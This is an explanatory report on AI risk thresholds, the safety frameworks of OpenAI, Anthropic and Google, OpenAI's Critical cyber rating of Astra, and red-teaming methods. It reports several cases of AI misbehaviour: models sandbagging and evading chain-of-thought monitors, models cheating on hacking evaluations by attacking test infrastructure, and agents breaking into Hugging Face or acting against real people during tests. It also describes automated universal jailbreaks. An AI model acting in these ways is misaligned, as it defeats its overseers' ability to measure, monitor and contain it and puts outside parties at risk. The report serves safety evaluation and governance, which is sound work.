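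Their broader conclusion, that open public access to such a model would exceed the $1 billion limit, is more robust. It holds at the bottom of the confidence interval. It also holds at the central estimate if better defences cancel all the added harm from phishing and common malware, because about $18 billion would remain. But it depends on their own guesses about how much the model helps more skilled attackers.

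Anterola and colleagues decline to give a figure for biological weapons. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody can observe how often people try, how often they succeed or how many die. Experts can estimate these numbers, but there are no outcomes to test their estimates against.

Existing tests also concentrate on knowledge, while the hardest parts of an attack are still mostly physical. In the worked example, an AI model that made planning certain to succeed but helped with nothing else could raise the overall chance of success at most fivefold. Anterola and colleagues caution against taking too much comfort from this, because AI tools for biological design and automated laboratories are starting to lower the physical barriers, and a step may have several routes to success. Three independent routes with a 5% chance each give an attacker about a 14% chance of getting past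 that step, nearly three times the estimate from a risk model that includes only one route.

### Limits set directly on uplift

A developer that cannot complete the calculation can instead set a limit on uplift, the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task when a model helps them. Deepika Raman and colleagues at Berkeley recommend such limits in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that waiting for reliable estimates is dangerous, so developers and governments should adopt "good, not perfect" thresholds now and err on the side of safety.

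They propose limits for eight kinds of risk, mostly in words. A model crosses the limit for autonomy if it can copy itself, for example, and the limit for deception if it can substantially and persistently mislead its evaluators about its abilities. The most precise figures are in a case study on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. There, a model presents an intolerable risk if, at any relevant stage of an attack, it does one of the following:

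- raises the attacker's chance of success by at least 25 percentage points
- raises the accuracy or completeness of attack plans by at least 25 points on a 100-point scale
- takes a non-expert halfway to expert performance, if that is a gain of at least 10 points

Under the last rule, if novices score 20 and experts score 80, a model that raises novices to 50 crosses the limit. If experts score only 36, a model that brings novices halfway to the expert score raises them by 8 points, which is too small a gain to count.

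These limits are easier to apply than a full risk model, because researchers can test them by comparing people with and without the AI model. But nobody derived them from a risk tolerance, and the two can lead to different conclusions. In the worked example, the planning step rises by 30 points, so the model crosses the 25-point limit. If planning rose only to 40%, and production to 10% as before, no step would gain 25 points. Yet the chance of a successful attack would quadruple to 0.4%, and the model would add 0.06 attacks a year, six times the tolerance. With only one attempt a year, the same model would add 0.003 attacks, well within the tolerance, but the uplift limit doesn't depend on the number of attempts. Raman and colleagues acknowledge the gap and say that, ideally, their thresholds would come with an explicit tolerance and estimates of likelihood.

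Campos and colleagues would allow a more capable model if its safeguards were strong enough. Raman and colleagues disagree here too, and want some thresholds set without regard to safeguards, because in early 2025 users could bypass almost all of them or remove them by further training. That rule is safer for an open-weight model, since the developer cannot keep safeguards at the required level on copies it does not hold. For a model that stays on the company's servers, it is reasonable to allow more capability with stronger safeguards, but only if the evidence that the safeguards work is as good as the evidence about what the model can do.

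### Safety margins and early warnings

A margin of safety is a gap between the threshold and the point at which the harm becomes intolerable. Raman and colleagues leave one by setting the threshold halfway to expert level rather than at expert level. The gap allows for abilities that tests miss or that users later add.

Part of the margin has to cover measurement error. If a trial finds an average uplift of 15 points, with a confidence interval from 3 to 27, the average is below a 25-point limit but the upper end of the interval is above it. Raman and colleagues treat an overlap like this as a reason to run a larger trial. Anterola and colleagues note that two successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate from about 3% to 56%. By the same method, a model that fails all ten attempts could still have a true success rate of up to about 31%.

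The results also depend on how much computing the testers allow. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, raising the limit tenfold improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Anterola and colleagues therefore propose a threshold for cyberattacks that fixes the computing budget, the testing software and the number of attempts in advance. A model crosses it, and needs stronger safeguards, once its rate of completing the whole simulated attack is distinguishable from zero. By their formula, a single success is enough. By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed the attack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six of ten, so both had already crossed the threshold.

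An early-warning level is set below the main threshold and triggers preparation rather than a halt. Raman and colleagues think that even a small detectable increase, such as 10% on one measure, should lead to more testing. They don't want it to count as intolerable, because such a rule would penalize developers for running sensitive tests.

*How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview model passed the company's alert level for cyberattacks in 2025. The alert worked as intended. Google thought a later version might reach the critical level within months and sped up its work on safeguards. Newman and colleagues object that Google alone had chosen the threshold and decided whether the model had crossed it.

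The warning level should be set below the threshold by a margin that depends on how fast models improve and how long the safeguards take to build. If scores rise by 5 points a month and the safeguards take four months, the margin has to be at least 20 points. If the developer tests only every two months, the margin has to be 10 points larger, since a model could pass the warning level just after a test.

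A warning must also be based on a test that models have not already mastered. Cybench was a reasonable indicator when Campos and colleagues used it in their example in February 2025, but by July 2026 Anterola and colleagues had ruled it out because leading models solved about 93% of its tasks.

None of these margins helps much if a model can recognise a test and deliberately underperform. Raman and colleagues suggest measuring how well a model can tell tests from real use. Without strong evidence that the model's goals are safe, they would treat an accuracy of 60% or more as an intolerable risk, where guessing would give 50%. They have little confidence in the 60% figure. A model could also hide its awareness by answering at random and scoring 50%. The proposal is more useful as a warning about other results, since developers have reason to distrust a model's low scores on other tests if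 it scores well above 50% on this one.

### Harms that fit the method poorly

The method needs events that can be counted, such as attacks with a beginning, a series of steps and a victim. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* claims to cover several serious risks, including harmful manipulation, but not diffuse ones that build up through chains of effects, such as disruption of the labour market. Discrimination is also hard to count this way. If a hiring tool slightly underrates applicants from one group, there is no attack to count, and the people it turns down may never find out that it underrated them. It is also hard to say how many unfair rejections are as bad as one large financial loss, because the answer depends more on values than on data.

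For discrimination, Raman and colleagues suggest comparing outcomes between groups as a ratio. A ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 usually indicates little disparity. If a bank's system approves 60% of men and 45% of women for loans, the ratio is 0.75, which is below that range.

They add that the ratio means little unless the bank also checks combinations of characteristics. A system could approve 60% of men and 60% of women overall, but 70% of younger men and only 50% of younger women, with the pattern reversed for older applicants. The overall ratio would be 1.0, but the ratio among younger applicants would be 0.71. The ratio also applies only to one bank's use of a model, so the original developer can't establish it once for every customer.

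Loss of public trust is harder still to measure. In their case study on misinformation, Raman and colleagues separate how often a model produces false statements from how much damage they do. The same error rate matters far more in medical advice than in tips on house plants. They recommend setting limits for each area of use, based on how reliable the model is, how severe and reversible the harm would be, and how far and how fast a false claim could spread. Developers can measure one part of this, calibration, by checking whether answers the model gives with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. Surveys of trust in the media can track the wider effect, but they can't show how much of a decline any one model caused.

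For sensitive uses, Raman and colleagues would prohibit deployment where both the estimated risk and the uncertainty are high. They cite a common healthcare standard for devices as an example of a limit: 95% reliability with 95% confidence. A tester could show that a device meets this standard by running 59 trials in a row without a failure. That may be adequate for some devices, but a chatbot that answered a million health questions a year with 95% reliability could give 50,000 wrong answers. A limit on the error rate should therefore be paired with a limit on the number of people exposed.

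Another option is to put a number on the likelihood but describe the severity in words. Campos and colleagues give the example of a 10% limit on the annual chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. A developer could set a similar limit on the chance that a court annuls an election because of faked recordings. This works when the harm is a recognisable event, but not when it is a slow decline in trust.

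Some of the Berkeley limits describe outcomes that become visible only after release. The limit for economic disruption, for instance, is crossed when AI displaces so many workers, without measures such as a basic income, that large groups fall into poverty. A developer cannot test for that beforehand. A government can use such a limit to decide when to restrict a system already in use, but by then many people will have lost their jobs.

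## The thresholds leading developers use, and what they did on reaching them

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each publish a policy that ties safeguards to capability thresholds. None of the policies gives a maximum probability for the harm it is meant to prevent. The companies revise these policies often. Anthropic issued five versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) between February and July 2026, ending with version 3.4, and Google published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) in April. OpenAI has been slower. When it released its Astra model in September 2026, it was still using the thresholds from version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It had published a separate document on legal compliance in May, but OpenAI (2026) still described the older framework as the foundation of its approach.

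### What counts as dangerous enough

OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical if it creates a new kind of danger.

In biology and chemistry, a High model gives meaningful help to a novice who wants to make a known threat. A Critical model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process itself when connected to laboratory equipment. In cybersecurity, a High model can automate attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automate the search for flaws that attackers could use. A Critical model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or can invent and carry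 out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. In self-improvement, a High model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, and a Critical model fully automates AI research.

OpenAI's framework covers only severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or economic losses of at least hundreds of billions of dollars. Even the $68 billion in annual damage that Anterola and colleagues estimated for public access to a model like Claude Mythos Preview falls below that threshold. OpenAI deals with smaller harms through other policies. In 2025 it moved persuasion out of the framework because the risks didn't fit the definition.

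Anthropic has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. The lower one is for helping people with basic technical training to make and use known kinds, and the higher one is for helping well-resourced teams to develop new kinds. A third applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and trust with sensitive assets, if those systems could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.

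The fourth threshold is automated research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI has probably doubled the pace of AI progress, so that two years' progress takes one. If progress normally multiplies the effective computing power behind a model by 9 each year, doubling the pace would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9).

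Google's main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels, which describe the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a foreseeable route. They cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. In April 2026 Google added two Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is significant but less than severe. One concerns weapons, and the other concerns stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches the second when it understands its own circumstances and evades basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out the model seriously undermining human control.

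Which risks a company sets thresholds for can matter more than how high it sets them. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so the hacking skill that slowed OpenAI's work on Astra would not by itself have crossed a threshold at Anthropic. Only Google has a threshold for manipulation, which it calls exploratory.

The companies agree on using a fixed baseline, at least for biological weapons. OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's baseline for new kinds of weapon is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, and Google's is a world without generative AI. The companies use the moving baseline later, when they decide how strong the safeguards have to be.

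### What a company must do on crossing a threshold

At the High level, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before releasing a model, and must protect the model from theft while developing it. At the Critical level, OpenAI must also control the risk during development, whether or not it plans a release. It must halt development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard, so it also controls how long the halt lasts.

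For each safeguard, OpenAI is supposed to choose a measure of how well it works and a level that measure must reach, much like the key control indicators that Campos and colleagues recommend. The framework does not specify those levels. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* accepts the general direction of the safeguards against misuse but says it is very unclear how much assurance would be enough. It describes the security principles as too general for anyone to judge the level of protection.

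Google sets an alert threshold below each Critical level, to leave time to respond before the next full assessment. A model that reaches the alert threshold triggers a response plan, but the plan can be to move the threshold if the model is still far from the Critical level and its risks are acceptable. If a model reaches the Critical level, Google must write a safety case (a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a given use), and an internal body must accept it before release. For misuse, these conditions apply only to release outside the company. Google can continue development as long as it judges the model's security adequate, and it may base that judgment on the security matching what others apply to similar models.

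For each threshold, Anthropic states what it plans to do itself and what it thinks every frontier developer should do. At the lower biological threshold, it plans to maintain a set of protections it calls ASL-3. These include classifiers (separate AI models that screen requests and answers), exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who report ways past the safeguards, and controls against theft. At the higher threshold, Anthropic would extend protections at least that strong to more kinds of use, and would tell policymakers about the most worrying routes to an attack.

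| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research and loss of control |
| Levels | High and Critical | Two for weapons, one for each other danger | Tracked and Critical |
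| Condition for release | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe harm | Protections match the company's plan; regular reports explain why benefits justify risks | Internal body accepts the remaining risk, with a safety case at Critical levels |
| Effect on development | Halt at Critical until safeguards are specified | Delay promised in two situations, both involving automated research | May continue if security is adequate |
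| If rivals are less careful | May lower safeguards, under three conditions | Does not promise to follow its industry-wide recommendations alone | May count rivals' models when judging added risk |
| Final decision | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |

Company executives make the final decision at both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, but the company's leadership appoints the group's members and can act without it. The board can reverse a decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company. The board and the trust must explicitly approve the decision only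 if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway. These arrangements are close to the one that experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues liked least, in which companies alone decide how much risk is acceptable.

### Anthropic's change of February 2026

Before February 2026, Anthropic had promised to keep the risk from its own models at an acceptable level whatever other developers did, and not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February, ended that promise. Anthropic now commits to plans it expects to carry out whatever its rivals do, and it publishes recommendations for the whole industry that it says it can't commit to following alone. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, publicly grades its own progress on them, and releases a risk report every three to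 six months.

Anthropic justified the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that the danger to society comes from all developers together. If one careful company paused to build safeguards while the others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. The careful company would also fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. The pause could therefore leave the world less safe than if the company had kept going. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

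Critics reply that Anthropic broke a commitment people had relied on. An unconditional promise is most useful when it is hard to keep. Someone who took a job at Anthropic or argued against regulation because of the promise can't now undo that choice. Every developer can also make the same collective-action argument. If each waits for the others to be careful, the least careful company sets the standard for all, which is the outcome Williams and colleagues warn about.

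Anthropic's argument shows why an unconditional promise might be unwise, but Anthropic could have kept the promise and added an exception for the situation it feared, as OpenAI's framework does. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, but only if it has rigorously confirmed the facts, judges that overall risk won't meaningfully increase, announces the change, and stays more protective than the rival. Anthropic instead promised less unconditionally and left most of the rest to judgement.

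Anthropic has kept two promises to delay, both limited to "highly capable" models, which it defines as those past the automated research threshold. If Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument and that its own safeguards are weaker than theirs. Neither promise applies if a close competitor cannot make such an argument. Nor do the promises cover a model that poses biological weapons risks, unless it is also past the automated research threshold.

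Anthropic's old policy had a threshold for automating AI research, known as AI R&D-4. On 10 February, the company concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it liked (Anthropic, 2026). The rewritten policy dropped the threshold two weeks later. This shows how hard it is to keep a threshold fixed when the test for it stops giving clear answers. Anthropic was not necessarily avoiding a requirement, because crossing AI R&D-4 would have obliged it to explain the risks from misaligned models, and it had already begun publishing reports on sabotage for its most capable models.

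Anthropic also had to clarify the replacement threshold in April 2026 and revise it again in July, to settle what happens if AI greatly speeds up research while other causes slow it down. If AI doubled the pace of research but a shortage of computing power halved it, overall progress would stay the same, and under the July version a model would not cross the threshold on those grounds. The reasoning is that the trend might simply continue, but this means that very strong research ability may not count towards the threshold as long as something else is holding progress back.

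### Astra and the Critical level

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, while it strengthened its security. OpenAI was already under pressure to be careful when Astra's test results arrived.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It had come to this conclusion the night before. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had been rated only High.

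OpenAI's framework requires extra safeguards during development for any model that has reached the Critical level or that OpenAI forecasts will reach it. Read strictly, it also requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified those safeguards. But OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. These included isolated test environments, limited network access, stronger protection for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and monitoring of every agent built on Astra.

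As of 18 August, a significant number of tasks were still on hold, as was the company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. If it raised a top-priority alarm, staff had 30 minutes to establish that the alarm was false. If they couldn't, they were expected to stop the activity.

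Whether this satisfied the halt clause is debatable. OpenAI could argue that on 7 August it only suspected that Astra was Critical, and that it had specified stricter controls by the time it announced its suspicion. But the framework describes safeguards in detail only for the High level. OpenAI had said in 2025 that it expected to update the document before any model became Critical, and on 18 August it still described an update as future work. So the company was deciding what a Critical model required while developing one.

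There was also some doubt about who inside OpenAI was doing this work. In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. Four days later, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical and announced that the safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model on 3 September, four weeks after first concluding that it couldn't rule out the Critical level.

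The evidence for the rating was strong but not uniform. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which experts gave Astra a goal, source code and standard tools, then supervised without offering ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break out of a browser's protections and run its own commands. The experts then found that this version lacked some of the usual defences, so they asked Astra to attack the official release. It succeeded in another 12 hours. Astra also found a way to take control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account.

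Irregular, a security firm that tested Astra for OpenAI, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of the firm's 226 challenges with real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have cited the lack of a successful attack to argue for a High rating, but it relied on the more alarming evidence. The UK AI Security Institute's later tests supported that decision.

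The case for release had to cover both people misusing Astra and Astra taking harmful actions that nobody had authorised. For misuse, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals at that rate would not be enough to stop a persistent attacker, who would succeed at least once in five independent tries about 36% of the time. OpenAI therefore added classifiers and monitoring, made the model more cautious with accounts it considers risky, and at first limited access for advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers.

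To test for unauthorised actions, OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking tasks on which they could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests, noting that a model with no observed failures may still be unreliable in other settings.

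OpenAI was relying on monitoring to contain Astra, a Critical model that was harder to monitor than its predecessor. The monitors read a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers or acts, and Astra was better at controlling what it wrote there. When testers instructed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed this on the day of release. The finding comes mostly from tests in which people told Astra to hide, and in ordinary tests it broke fewer safety rules than GPT-5.6 Sol.

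### Decisions about biological weapons

Most threshold decisions are less dramatic than the one on Astra's cybersecurity rating, and depend on how a company interprets test scores. For Astra's biological rating, for example, OpenAI used four tests for the High level, each with a score that it treats as a sign that a model may have crossed the threshold. Because Astra refuses some dangerous questions, OpenAI also calculated each score as if every refusal were a correct answer.

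| Test | Warning score | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Fixing errors in published laboratory methods | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge that is hard to find in print | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Fixing errors in unpublished laboratory methods | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra exceeded three of the four warning scores, but it exceeded the one for hands-on knowledge only because OpenAI counted refusals as correct. That is a sensible way to score refusals, since someone might later find a way around them. OpenAI treated the model as High as a precaution. Under the framework, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence together rather than using a fixed rule to convert the scores into a rating.

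For the Critical level, OpenAI ran four tests of whether Astra could predict the behaviour of proteins and viruses, and Astra fell short of the warning score on all of them. Three of the tests were new, and OpenAI set their warning scores partly by surveying 14 outside experts. It says such scores are difficult to set and expects to change them. The tests also measure the danger only indirectly. For example, one concerns viruses that infect bacteria, and another a human protein that is not itself a threat. Low scores are therefore weaker evidence of safety than failure at the dangerous task itself, which nobody should test, would be.

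In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower threshold, which covers known kinds of weapon. In November, it judged that the more capable Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold.

A model crosses that higher threshold if it could replace one of the few hundred leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit, and so let the team develop and use a new weapon with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. Anthropic revised the definition in May 2026 to match the danger more closely. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the decision on Mythos 5.2 but doubted that tests like these would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

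If Mythos 5.2 had been judged to reach the higher threshold, Anthropic's plan under its July policy would only have been to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more kinds of use. Its recommendation for the industry at that threshold is much more demanding. Developers should be able to argue that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to get past the safeguards reliably or cause a catastrophe with a stolen copy of the model. Anthropic says it expects to meet its recommendation for the lower threshold continuously, but it makes no such statement about the higher one.

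### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would use the time to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also stopped general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making AI more capable.

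The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect of the training delay in December. Its median estimate was that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay's length. A small effect is plausible because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued and one company's pause does not stop its competitors. This supports part of the collective-action argument, since a single company gains the world very little time by stopping alone. The delay may still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses it to fix a weakness in its own security, a benefit the forecast barely addresses.

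### Whether the thresholds constrained anyone

A threshold constrains a company only if the company would have acted differently without it, and outsiders can rarely tell whether it would have. OpenAI's handling of Astra is the best evidence that a threshold has constrained a developer. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described it as possibly the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of its cyber abilities. The stricter controls applied to work that OpenAI would otherwise have continued, and the monitoring used considerable computing power. OpenAI also announced its suspicion before it had to, which made it harder to release the model quietly with ordinary safeguards.

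The Hugging Face incident makes it hard to tell how much the threshold affected OpenAI's actions. The two-week pause in training followed the break-in, and OpenAI gave both the incident and Astra's abilities as reasons for tightening its safeguards. A company that had just lost control of its agents might have done much the same without a framework. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI also deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key part in the break-in. No threshold led to a deactivation in these cases, and Astra, which crossed OpenAI's highest threshold, went on sale within a month.

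Anthropic's delay is even weaker evidence. Its July policy lets the company pause whenever it sees fit, and Amodei presented the delay as a choice, not as the result of crossing a threshold. The policy did commit Anthropic to keeping its protections in place for the lower biological threshold, which constrains how it releases models but not whether it builds them. Most of the conditions in Google's framework also apply to release.

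Outsiders have had trouble holding companies to these policies. In 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave companies low grades on stating a verifiable risk tolerance, and the Astra decision shows the same weakness. OpenAI defines how much harm counts as severe but not what likelihood of that harm is acceptable. When it announced that Astra's safeguards were sufficient, it published the 91.5% refusal rate but not what rate would have been too low for release.

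## Red-teaming a model to see whether it has reached a threshold

OpenAI rated Astra as Critical after experts had it attack real software and it succeeded. OpenAI then defended the release partly with tests in which Astra refused most attempts to misuse it. Both kinds of test are red-teaming, which Barrett and colleagues count among the minimum steps for any developer of a large general-purpose model. They also want developers to consider the results whenever they decide whether to proceed with a model.

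### Capability tests and safeguard tests

A capability test measures what a model can do with its safeguards switched off. A safeguard test measures how hard it is to get dangerous help from the model with them on. The first test supplies the risk indicator and the second supplies the control indicator that Campos and colleagues want developers to pair with it.

A developer that tests a model only with its safeguards on can't tell whether the model failed a task because it refused or because it lacked the ability. A refusal is much weaker evidence of safety than inability, because a user may find a way around it and a thief who copies the model can train it away.

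Anyone can retrain their own copy of an open-weight model, so a test of its safeguards has to include retraining. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported on one safeguard, filtering dangerous material out of the data used to train protein models. AISI found that the filtering was effective but might not last if someone trained the model further.

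### The procedure

A red team derives a threat scenario from the threshold. If the threshold is that a model can break into a well-defended company without human help, the team has to write down the attacker's starting point, target, goal and budget, and what counts as success, before anyone runs the model. Otherwise it may collect only anecdotes that nobody can compare with the threshold. The scenario should also specify which tools the model can use, since Ziosi and colleagues note that a frontier model's capabilities depend on how people prompt it and what software they connect it to.

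The team then needs specialists in the field, who can judge whether the scenario is realistic and whether a convincing answer would work in practice. It also needs people who know how to get good work out of a model. A virologist who rarely uses chatbots may underestimate a model after a few bad answers, and an engineer who knows no virology may be impressed by a plan that would fail.

Next, the team decides which version of the model to test and which safeguards to leave on. A capability test should use the strongest version available, and a safeguard test should use the exact version and settings that customers will get. Early results can go out of date quickly. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that one version of Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network in three of ten attempts, and a newer version in six. The difference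 could be luck, but the newer version also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which no earlier model had done.

Drawing out a model's full ability, which researchers call elicitation, can take a lot of work. The team tries different instructions, gives the model suitable tools and plenty of computing power, and lets it correct its own mistakes. The team should stop only when more effort no longer improves the results, because a determined attacker may spend months doing the same.

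The team records every attempt, including failures, along with the instructions, everything the model wrote and did, and the time and cost. It should also record partial progress. In tests published in April 2026, AISI counted how many of the 32 steps in the company-network attack each model completed. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16. If AISI had counted only completed attacks, Opus 4.6 would have scored zero.

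Someone also has to monitor the tests as they run. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. The institute had run one hacking challenge 122 times, with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. In 10 of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an AI agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Cutting off the internet would probably have prevented this, but real attackers have internet access. Teams should usually isolate tests of dangerous skills anyway, but they then have to treat the results as a possible underestimate of what the model can do.

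Graders apply the criteria that the team wrote at the start, ideally without knowing which model or group produced the work. They also have to check how a model got its result. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. Finding the answer in the test software doesn't show that a model can break into a network, although the developer should still want to know that the model cheats.

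After the developer fixes a weakness, the red team repeats the original attacks and then tries new ones designed to get around the fix. The new attacks are needed because the fix may block only the wording used in the original ones.

### Human and automated attackers

People are good at thinking of new kinds of attack, but they are slow and expensive. In automated red-teaming, a program, often another language model, writes attacks, tries them and builds on the ones that come closest to working. It can make thousands of attempts overnight. In February 2026 AISI described an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems. A universal jailbreak is a method that gets past a model's safeguards for many different requests. A developer that tests its safeguards only with people may therefore face stronger attacks than the ones it tested.

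Automated attacks usually need automated grading, because they produce thousands of answers, too many for people to read. Suppose a program makes 10,000 attempts and ten succeed. A grader that wrongly flags 1% of the failures will flag about 100 harmless answers as well as the ten dangerous ones, so fewer than one flag in ten is correct. An expert has to read the flagged answers before anyone reports a success rate, and should also read a sample of the rest to check for successful attacks the grader missed.

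It makes sense for people to look for new approaches and for programs to try many variations of each. This division matters less in capability tests of AI agents, because the model carries out the attack itself. In these tests, experts spend most of their time building a realistic target and working out what the model did.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose a red team makes 300 attempts to get past a safeguard and they all fail. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. At *p* = 1%, that is about 4.9%, so the team can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 1%. This upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts, all of them failures. That may be worth doing, because an attacker with a 1% chance per attempt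 would probably get through within 100 independent attempts.

The 300 attempts may also be much less informative than they look. Suppose they consist of 15 ideas with 20 variations each. If a safeguard that stops one variation nearly always stops the other 19, the team has in effect made 15 attempts, and the upper bound rises to about 18%. This is a reason to report how many distinct methods the team tried as well as the total number of attempts.

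Real attackers also adapt. Each refusal gives them a clue about what triggers the safeguard, so their hundredth attempt may be far more likely to work than their first. Once one person finds a reliable method and publishes it, the success rate for everyone else can jump from almost nothing to nearly 100%. Testing with a fixed method can't rule that out, however many attempts fail. It is more useful to know how much skilled effort went into finding a way through. For example, five experienced testers might have worked for three weeks, adapting as they went, and found nothing that worked reliably.

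In a capability test, one genuine success shows that the model can do the task, but not how reliably. A test with no successes is harder to interpret, because the upper bound it puts on the model's ability applies only to the model version, tools and budget that the team used.

### AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

AISI planted weaknesses in its earlier simulated networks for models to find. Those networks also lacked the defensive tools and active defenders of a well-protected company. In 2026 AISI spent five months building a harder network, called Zero Energy, with no planted route in. It imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped build it and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design.

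The models started with a connection to the network but no login details. AISI told them to take control of the research division's Windows systems and gave them no other guidance. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced unusually clear results on 1 December.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
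| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated equipment fault. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs, which gives 95% confidence that its true success rate under these conditions is above about 78%. Cost also matters, because a criminal who can afford one attempt at $168 can probably afford many.

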